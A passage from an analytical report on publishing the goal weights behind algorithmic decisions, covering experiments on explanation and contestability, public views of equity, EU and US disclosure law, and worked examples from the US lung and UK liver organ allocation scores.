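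Yu and colleagues also measured how trust in the predictions changed. Among people who used the interface, 22% came to trust the predictions more and 25% less. Some gained trust because they now knew how the algorithm worked. One lost trust after realising that researchers could adjust the settings to get almost any result they wanted. These people had mostly learned the same facts but judged them differently. For example, an accuracy of about 70% reassured one participant and alarmed another.

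### Explanation and control

People can easily say they trust a prediction tool when nothing depends on it. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, gave participants a small real stake by asking 71 people, in 23 groups of two to seven, to divide drinks, crisps and chocolate that they could take home. Each person distributed points among the items to show how much they wanted them, and an algorithm from the website Spliddit proposed a division.

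The algorithm maximised the product of everyone's benefits, which is the Nash solution, or alpha-fairness with $\alpha = 1$. The experiment is therefore a test of explaining a welfare function to the people it affects. Participants rated the fairness of the division three times:

1. after seeing only the result
2. after reading a step-by-step explanation of the algorithm's standards and seeing a table of everyone's points and items
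3. after trying out other divisions, discussing them and getting the chance to change the result as a group

In interviews, participants said that the explanation of the standards did not by itself make the result seem fair. The ratings cannot confirm this, because people rated again only after seeing both the explanation and the table of each member's points. Some people were reassured to see in the table that everyone had received a similar number of points. Others had assumed that everyone got their first choice, and became less satisfied when they saw that one member had received far fewer points than the rest.

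One participant did not object to the algorithm's standard until he saw the division it produced. He then said he would have preferred a smaller gap between the highest and lowest totals, even if the totals were lower. In effect, he was asking for a higher $\alpha$, though he had not learned the symbol. His case suggests that people can criticize a formula once they see it alongside its results.

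Having control over the result had a more consistent effect. After the third stage, every group regarded the algorithm's division as fair, although only five of the 23 groups had changed it. Some of the other 18 had looked for a better division and found that any change would leave someone worse off. Others said the discussion helped because they learned why people wanted particular items.

The design cannot separate these explanations because participants always received control last and together with a discussion, so the discussion alone might have produced the effect. The participants also sat in the same room and divided snacks worth one to five dollars each, whereas loan applicants never meet and a bank is unlikely to let them renegotiate its cut-offs.

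Some of the interviews suggest that an explanation can make people less willing to object. After seeing how their points had led to the result, several participants blamed themselves or each other, rather than the algorithm, for a poor division. In one group, a member wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more, and both agreed. The group kept the original division because a third person pointed out that the change would greatly reduce the giver's published score.

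*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) separates the effect of explaining a decision from the effect of letting people contest it. Explanations improved people's view of the information they received, and a way to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure. An organisation therefore shouldn't expect a better explanation to make up for the lack of an appeal. Human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived fairness.

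Appealing one decision is also different from challenging the weighting. If a bank has recorded an applicant's income wrongly, an appeal can correct the record and perhaps the decision, but it will not change the bank's penalty weight, which applies to everybody. Someone who thinks the weight itself is wrong needs a way to reach whoever set it, and none of these experiments tested one.

### What people want published

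Few people will look for a weighting unless something goes wrong. This was a main finding of *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study by BritainThinks for the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Over about four weeks, 32 members of the public took part in video discussions and online exercises about algorithms in recruitment, policing and parking. At first, they were barely aware that public bodies used algorithms.

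Participants wanted all the information to be available somewhere, but most expected to read it only if they had a problem. They settled on two tiers. The first would tell people directly that an algorithm was in use, what it was for and how to ask a question. The second would hold everything else, for anyone who looked for it. BritainThinks found that, within the second tier, participants cared most about a description of the algorithm, followed by its purpose and a way to get in touch. Privacy and the data behind the algorithm came next, then the role of staff, the risks and the likely effects. Participants cared less about the companies involved, and least about the technical details.

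None of these categories specifically covers how the system weighs one goal or group against another. An organisation could disclose the weighting under purpose, effects or technical details. Participants cared least about technical details and put purpose near the top, so more people would see the weighting if it were described as part of the purpose ("we accept 8 fewer applications a day to reach more Spanish speakers") than if $\lambda$ were listed as a technical detail.

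The sample was small and chosen for variety, so the ranking is only a rough guide to public opinion. Trust and interest can also move in opposite directions, as they did for one participant. His trust in the recruitment algorithm fell from 2 out of 10 to 1, but by the end he said he was very likely to look up more information about it. Whether the process succeeded with him depends on whether it was meant to build trust in the algorithm or to make him want to check it.

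Much larger surveys in Germany seem at first to show that people care little about transparency. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* (2022), more than 3,000 people chose between versions of an algorithm that predicted burglaries or skin cancer. The versions differed in running cost, transparency, how far the developers had involved the people affected, and the true positive rate (the share of burglaries or cancers the algorithm caught). Each person made ten choices and could always choose to have no algorithm. The researchers used these choices to estimate how many percentage points of the true positive rate people would give up for each of the other features.

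People would give up about 4 percentage points of effectiveness for transparency when the algorithms caught 5% to 15% of cases, and more than 6 points when they caught 85% to 95%. The researchers conclude that people will trade transparency away for small gains in effectiveness, but whether these gains are small is debatable. An algorithm that goes from catching 5% of burglaries to catching 9% has nearly doubled its success. At the higher rates, people would accept about six more missed cases in every 100 to have transparency, which could equally well mean that they value it highly.

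These surveys also defined "transparency" narrowly, to mean that the organisation using the algorithm could see how it worked or that independent experts had tested it. Respondents were not choosing whether the public should see a weighting. The surveys left out false alarms and differences between groups, so they don't show how much effectiveness people would give up to learn how a system treats different groups.

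### How people judge equity

Readers may also interpret "fairer" differently from the designers who wrote the notice. Designers usually measure unfairness as a gap between groups, but *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* suggests that the public looks mainly at how the worse-off group is doing. In its main experiment, about 1,600 American adults rated an imaginary school district. The researchers randomly varied the district's overall pass rate, its pass rate for low-income students and its spending per student, and showed these figures alongside the state averages.

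Only the low-income pass rate affected how equitable people thought the district was. The overall pass rate made no detectable difference, even though the gap depends on it. Take two districts with pass rates that the experiment used:

| | All students | Low-income students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| District 2 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

The results imply that people would rate district 1 as more equitable, although its gap is twice as large. A second experiment with about 900 people used the pass rate of African American students instead of the low-income rate and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects.

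A hospital can improve its fairness metric by levelling down, such as by missing more cancers in the better-off group to narrow the gap between groups. These results suggest that many readers would not consider the hospital more equitable if they saw each group's figures. A notice that gives only the gap omits the figures they would use to judge.

The researchers also conclude that the public is unwilling to trade equity off against effectiveness, because a better low-income pass rate improved people's ratings by about the same amount whatever the overall pass rate was. But people willing to trade one for the other at a constant rate would give the same pattern of ratings. When participants rated how comfortable they would be sending a child to the district, a five-point rise in the overall pass rate raised comfort by 0.32 on a five-point scale, and the same rise in the low-income rate raised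 it by 0.21. One point on the low-income rate was therefore worth about two thirds of a point on the overall rate. Participants did not have to choose between two districts, so the experiment cannot show whether people would refuse such a trade.

People disagree more when a system openly favours one group. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one about hiring and the other about bail. Some participants read that an algorithm treated similar people alike whatever their group, others that it favoured people from historically marginalised groups over similar candidates or defendants (which the researchers call "affirmative"), and others that it favoured people from historically privileged groups ("discriminatory"). The descriptions did not use these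 two labels. A comparison group read nothing about how the algorithm treated different groups.

Participants of all political views approved of equal treatment. In hiring, they rated the affirmative algorithm lower than the fair one but higher than the discriminatory one, and the more liberal they were, the more they trusted and supported it. In bail decisions, they rated the affirmative algorithm about as badly as the discriminatory one overall, but participants from racial minorities viewed it more favourably than white participants did. Telling participants about past and present discrimination in the field made no detectable difference, so an organisation that includes this information in its disclosure may not persuade its critics.

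The "fair" algorithm in these experiments applies one standard to everyone, as a bank does when it uses a single cut-off. In the lending example, that cut-off approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Some participants might have been less enthusiastic if Lima and colleagues had shown them unequal results like these. A bank could therefore win approval by describing its single standard, or divide its readers by describing the separate cut-offs needed for equal approval rates. People need to see both the standard and the results to judge either policy.

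The experiments also did not specify how strongly the affirmative algorithm favoured anyone. "More likely to recommend" could mean one extra interview per 100 or 50 extra. Someone might support the first and oppose the second, so these results give evidence of people's views on the direction of a weighting but little on its size.

### Why more trust can be a bad sign

A good disclosure should raise trust in systems that deserve it and lower it in those that don't. Suppose a regulator tests two kinds of notice about a group of lenders. Half the lenders are well run, and the other half have ignored a fairer model that would have been equally profitable. With a vague notice, 70% of readers trust each kind of lender. With a clear notice, 80% trust the well-run lenders and 20% trust the others. Average trust falls from 70% to 50%, but only the clear notice helps readers tell the lenders apart.

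If an experiment describes only one system and trust goes up, the researchers cannot tell whether the notice informed people or merely reassured them. The nearly even split that Yu and colleagues found is just as hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much trust the predictions deserved. A better experiment would use the same form of notice for a good system and a bad one, and test whether readers trusted the good one more.

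Acceptance has a similar problem, because people tend to rate an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour, even if it is very biased against other groups. A bank that surveyed only its approved borrowers would probably find that they accepted its weighting, whatever it was. The people who lose out are the least likely to accept a weighting, and a survey of GetCalFresh's applicants would miss those who never saw an ad.

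The ability to contest a decision is the hardest outcome to measure with a questionnaire, because people can feel that they have a say when they do not. The groups dividing snacks could change the result, but a bank offering an appeal that never succeeded might get some of the same improvement in perceived fairness until people found out. A test of whether people can contest decisions should count how many found a mistake or made a good objection, and how many of those got something changed.

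### Testing a weight in a real system

None of these studies tested the disclosure of a numerical value weight in a deployed system. Lee and colleagues explained a working formula, but it allocated snacks in a laboratory. Yu and colleagues used real court records in a tool that no court used. The GetCalFresh survey came closest to a real decision, since respondents saw trade-offs measured from live advertisements and the organisation later changed its budget. But the survey asked the public what to choose and did not test how applicants reacted to a published choice.

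A large lender could run the missing experiment by randomly sending refused applicants one of three letters. One would be the usual refusal, another would add the exchange rate between profit and the approval gap, and the third would add a short list of the options the lender had considered. The lender could ask applicants what would happen to its profit if it narrowed the gap further, and count the appeals and objections that led to a change. If 2% of people who got the usual letter appealed successfully, detecting a rise to 3% would take about 3,800 people per letter. Most laboratory studies could not recruit that many, but a large lender refuses far more applicants than that in a year.

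## Legal duties and organisations that publish their weights

Few lenders will test how applicants react to a published weighting unless they have to publish one, and the law rarely requires it. Most legal duties cover input weights, meaning how much a fact about a person, such as income, affects that person's score. They seldom cover goal weights, meaning how much of one aim an organisation will give up for another, such as how much profit it will give up to narrow the gap in approval rates between groups.

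| Rule | Who gets the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Authorities and certifiers | What the system optimises for (from December 2027) |
| EU data protection law | The person affected, on request | How the system used that person's data |
| EU Digital Services Act | Everyone | The main ranking criteria and why they matter, without numbers |
| New York City hiring law | Everyone | Selection rates for each group |
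| UK algorithmic transparency records | Everyone | Purpose, data, performance and risks |

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering goal weights. It requires technical documentation for "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, this documentation must state what the system is designed to optimise for and how relevant its parameters are. It must also give the system's accuracy for specific groups and explain why the performance metrics are appropriate.

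A penalty weight belongs in this document, because a bank that maximises profit minus a penalty for unequal approval rates is not optimising for profit alone. Annex IV also requires a description of decisions about trade-offs, but only those in the technical solutions chosen to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and data quality. Under this heading, a bank could describe how it balanced accuracy against robustness without mentioning how it balanced profit against fairness.

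The public has no right to see the document. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes it as information for national authorities and for the bodies that certify systems. An equality body that needs the document for its work can request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the company if necessary.

The amendment also postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and keeps its design unchanged may therefore never have to write the document. It is unclear whether a new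 penalty weight would count as a significant change.

Another part of the amendment makes it easier to report results by group. An organisation can't publish approval rates by ethnicity if it isn't allowed to know anyone's ethnicity. Companies that build or use AI systems may now process such data to detect and correct bias, provided that no other data would work and that they delete the data afterwards.

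The Act gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Article 86*). The starting date is 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amendment did not change it. But the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right yet. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation should cover the system's purpose, the data used and how they led to the outcome. On a generous reading, "purpose" could include the weights given to each goal.

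### A credit score with "equal weighting"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, explains that the company had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

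Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently rated her as not creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied, including the reason for any difference between the two results.

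The Court of Justice also ruled that neither sending someone a complex formula nor describing every step of the calculation meets this duty. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the applicant to get the formula, her value for each factor and a year of other scores produced by the same rule, so that she could check the firm's account, but the Court of Justice did not require all of this.

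In such cases, a firm can no longer withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. It must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The ruling still leaves goal weights largely undisclosed. A bank might tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with 200 euros more income a month. This would help her, but she would not learn how much profit the bank gives up to narrow the approval gap. If the bank used separate cut-offs for each group, though, her group would be a factor in the decision, so the explanation should arguably mention it.

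The Digital Services Act requires a more public kind of disclosure, but only for recommender systems, which choose what people see on online platforms. Article 27, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires platforms to state the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for the relative importance of each.

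Platforms can meet the disclosure duty in Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) without giving numerical weights. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that platforms need not list every parameter and that this duty does not cover search engines. A jobs website could say that it ranks vacancies mainly by how well they match a user's profile, because users want relevant results. It might not have to mention a small adjustment that shows well-paid jobs equally often to men and women. Verfassungsblog (2023) cautions that whether Article 27 produces meaningful transparency will depend on how it is interpreted.

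### Audits and registers that anyone can read

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results online. The summary gives the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. It also gives each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest rate among the groups.

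If a tool selects 50% of men and 20% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4. The law sets no minimum ratio, but an employer that wanted a higher one could raise it to 1 by selecting only 20% of men. The summary includes the selection rates, so a reader could spot this levelling down by comparing two years of audits. But the summary does not show how well the selected candidates perform, so readers cannot tell what the employer gave up for a better ratio.

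Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 paper *Null Compliance* and found posted audits from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, since employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

British government departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for them in 2024 under government policy rather than statute. Each record has a short summary and a longer technical part, much like the two tiers that participants in the BritainThinks study preferred. The template covers purpose, data, performance, risks and alternatives considered. It has no separate field for the balance between goals, so officials can complete it without stating a weighting. As with Amsterdam's register, a record can describe a team's precautions at length without showing how well the system works.

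### Weightings the law forbids

Anti-discrimination law can make a weighting unlawful even if it is disclosed. A high penalty on unequal approval rates usually leads to separate cut-offs for different groups, which can be direct discrimination. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex. Giving no weight to equality can also be unlawful, because European law and some American statutes prohibit unjustified indirect discrimination, known in the United States as disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 weakened this limit by telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement less priority, and the CFPB has since dropped the disparate-impact test for credit. Job applicants can still sue because the federal employment statute still covers disparate impact, and states such as New Jersey have their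 own rules.

### The American lung score

One of the most detailed public weightings determines who is first in line for a donated lung in the United States. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), under the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), sets the rules. Before March 2023, the rules sorted candidates into groups by criteria such as blood type and distance from the donor, then ranked them within each group. A briefing paper by OPTN (2021) proposed ranking everyone by a single score.

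The weights add up to about 100 points. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original and revised versions.

| Component | Weight from March 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over the next year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Outcome (expected survival over five years after a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 |
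| Past living organ donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Distance between the two hospitals | 10 | 15 |

This is a points formula that uses statistical predictions, not a system that learns its own weights. For each component, a rating scale converts a fact about the candidate into a rating from 0 to 100%. The score is the weighted sum of these ratings.

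The predictions come from two survival models. Each starts from a baseline curve $S_0(t)$, the probability that a reference patient is still alive on day $t$, and adjusts it for the candidate's characteristics $x$, such as age, need for oxygen and how far the person can walk in six minutes:

$$S(t) = S_0(t)^{\exp(\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots)}$$

Adding up the daily survival probabilities gives the expected days of survival within one year or five years. The coefficients $\beta$ are public, and HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* works through an example in enough detail for readers to catch a slip, where it calculates the exponent for a hypothetical patient as 3.063 but labels the adjusted curve with 3.083.

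### Equal weights with unequal effects

Urgency and outcome have the same weight, but they rarely contribute the same number of points. If $d$ is a candidate's expected days of survival in the next year without a transplant, and $s$ is the expected days in the five years after one, then

$$\text{urgency points} = 23.61\times\frac{25^{\,1-d/365}-1}{24}, \qquad \text{outcome points} = 23.61\times\frac{s}{1826}$$

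One of HRSA's example patients is a 69-year-old who is expected to live 200 days without a transplant and 1,270 days after one. This patient gets 3.2 points for urgency and 16.4 for outcome. A candidate gets half the urgency points only if expected survival falls to about 74 days. The urgency curve is deliberately steep for the sickest patients, and HRSA acknowledges that the shape of a rating scale can come from a value judgement as well as from data.

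The formulas also imply an exchange rate. For a patient with 200 expected days, losing one day adds as many points as gaining 2.9 days after a transplant. The equivalent gain is about 14 days for a patient with only 20 expected days, and about 0.8 days for one with 347. The score therefore gives a lost day more weight when a patient has less time left, as a prioritarian would, but nobody could tell this from the two equal weights.

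People with type O blood can accept lungs from only about half of donors. HRSA's blood type scale is stretched so that they get all 4.72 points. Without the stretch, the same curve would give them about 0.8 points, even though the published weight would be the same.

The full formula can also produce rankings that few people would guess from the list of components. HRSA's 69-year-old scores 40.7 points, even with the bonus for having been a living donor. A 16-year-old in the same guide, who is expected to survive 347 of the next 365 days, scores 67.6. The teenager gets almost no points for urgency, but 18.9 for age and 14.1 for being very hard to match.

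### How OPTN chose and explained the weights

OPTN set the weights by combining people's stated or implied priorities with modelling. According to Valapour and colleagues, several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers weights from choices, led to weights of 15% for the three biological components and 20% for patient access (the points for children and past donors). OPTN's lung committee then asked for further analysis of how different weights on urgency, outcome and distance would affect patients. The final score gave patient access 25%, rather than the 20% from the preference analysis.

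The public could comment before the lung allocation policy took effect. Miller's consultation paper, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, had separate chapters on the weights, the rating scales and the likely effects on particular groups of patients. *Changes in Lung Allocation* (Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, 2021) describes an online dashboard where anyone could change the weights and see how the order of patients changed. Users could also compare two candidates or try different rating scales.

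A week before the launch, the Lung Transplant Foundation held an online session with OPTN speakers, summarised in *Transplant Talk* (2023). It acknowledged that the change might make patients anxious and told them they only had to learn about the new score. Neither the session nor the dashboard shows how many patients understood the weighting.

Early results were good. Columbia University researchers compared patients before and after the rule changes of 2017 and 2023, using data on 24,368 patients listed since 2015 (Periop Leader, 2025). RT Magazine reports that the most urgent 5% of patients were three times less likely to die waiting under the new score than before 2017. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights, since the 2023 policy also abolished the geographical groups and medical care changed over the decade.

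### A small change in weight and a large change in scale

In November 2025, OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on distance in lung allocation from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion. HRSA had found that more lungs were going to patients out of the official order, and the board hoped that shorter journeys would make the order easier to follow. The board used an emergency procedure, so the public comment period came after the vote. The change took effect in May 2026 and lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

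The board raised the weight from 10% to 15% and also replaced the rating scale, which made the change larger than the new weight alone would have. Under the old formulas, a candidate whose hospital was 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one at 400 miles. The difference is now 9 points, about seven times as large.

Suppose one candidate is 100 miles from the donor and is expected to live 200 days without a transplant. Another is identical except for being sicker and 1,000 miles away. Under the old score, the distant candidate ranked first if they were expected to live less than about 164 days without a transplant. Under the new one, the threshold is about 67 days. Lungs rarely travel further than 1,000 miles, so this example is close to the extreme. Outsiders can calculate these thresholds only because OPTN published both sets of formulas.

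Many people objected to the change in comments on the web version of OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. Two directors of a lung transplant programme in Florida feared that older patients with scarred lungs, who already get fewer outcome points, would lose offers from distant donors. Several commenters said that OPTN's own lung committee had unanimously opposed the change, and one cited early modelling that suggested more deaths among high-risk patients. These claims come from opponents, and the board's paper contains no estimate of the effect on deaths.

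One commenter, Neeraj Sinha, wanted the old weights back. If distance had to keep its 15%, Sinha proposed taking the extra five points entirely from the priority for children, lowering it from 20 to 15, so that other patients would keep their points for urgency and blood type. People can make such a specific counter-proposal only when they know the weights.

The web page also shows how easily a disclosure can confuse people. In late May 2026 it still listed the old weights under the heading "Current", although the new ones had applied since 7 May. A note elsewhere on the page mentioned that some of the changes were already in effect.

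### The British liver score

Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has offered most livers from deceased donors in the United Kingdom according to a transplant benefit score. The score is a patient's expected survival over the next five years with the transplant minus their expected survival over the same period without it. It has no separate weights for urgency and outcome, but the choice of time limit has much the same effect.

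Suppose a 30-year-old would live for three years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live for two years without one and ten with one. The younger patient would gain 27 years and the older patient eight. But within the five-year limit, the younger patient gains only two years and the older patient three, so the older patient comes first. A young patient gets no credit for the decades after year five, and loses points for being likely to survive longer without a transplant.

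The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the score put younger patients at a disadvantage. Arvind Narayanan and three colleagues argued in 2024 that the five-year limit was a large part of the reason. The limit's effect follows from the formula, but its size depends on which patients are waiting. NHS Blood and Transplant's own evaluation of the first two years found fewer deaths on the waiting list. A fall in total deaths is a serious point in the score's favour, but it does not answer the complaint about which patients bear the risk.

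The American lung score also counts survival only up to five years after a transplant, so a patient who would live for six years scores much the same as one who would live for forty. Patients who joined the waiting list before turning 18 get separate points that compensate for this, but a patient who joined at 25 does not.

Neither formula covers everything that affects a patient's chances. American hospitals can ask a review board to grant a lung patient extra points, and organs sometimes go to patients out of order, so the published ranking does not always decide who receives an organ. Sinha adds that the lung score ranks only people whom doctors have already referred and listed. If doctors referred poorer patients later than richer ones, no one could tell from the weights.
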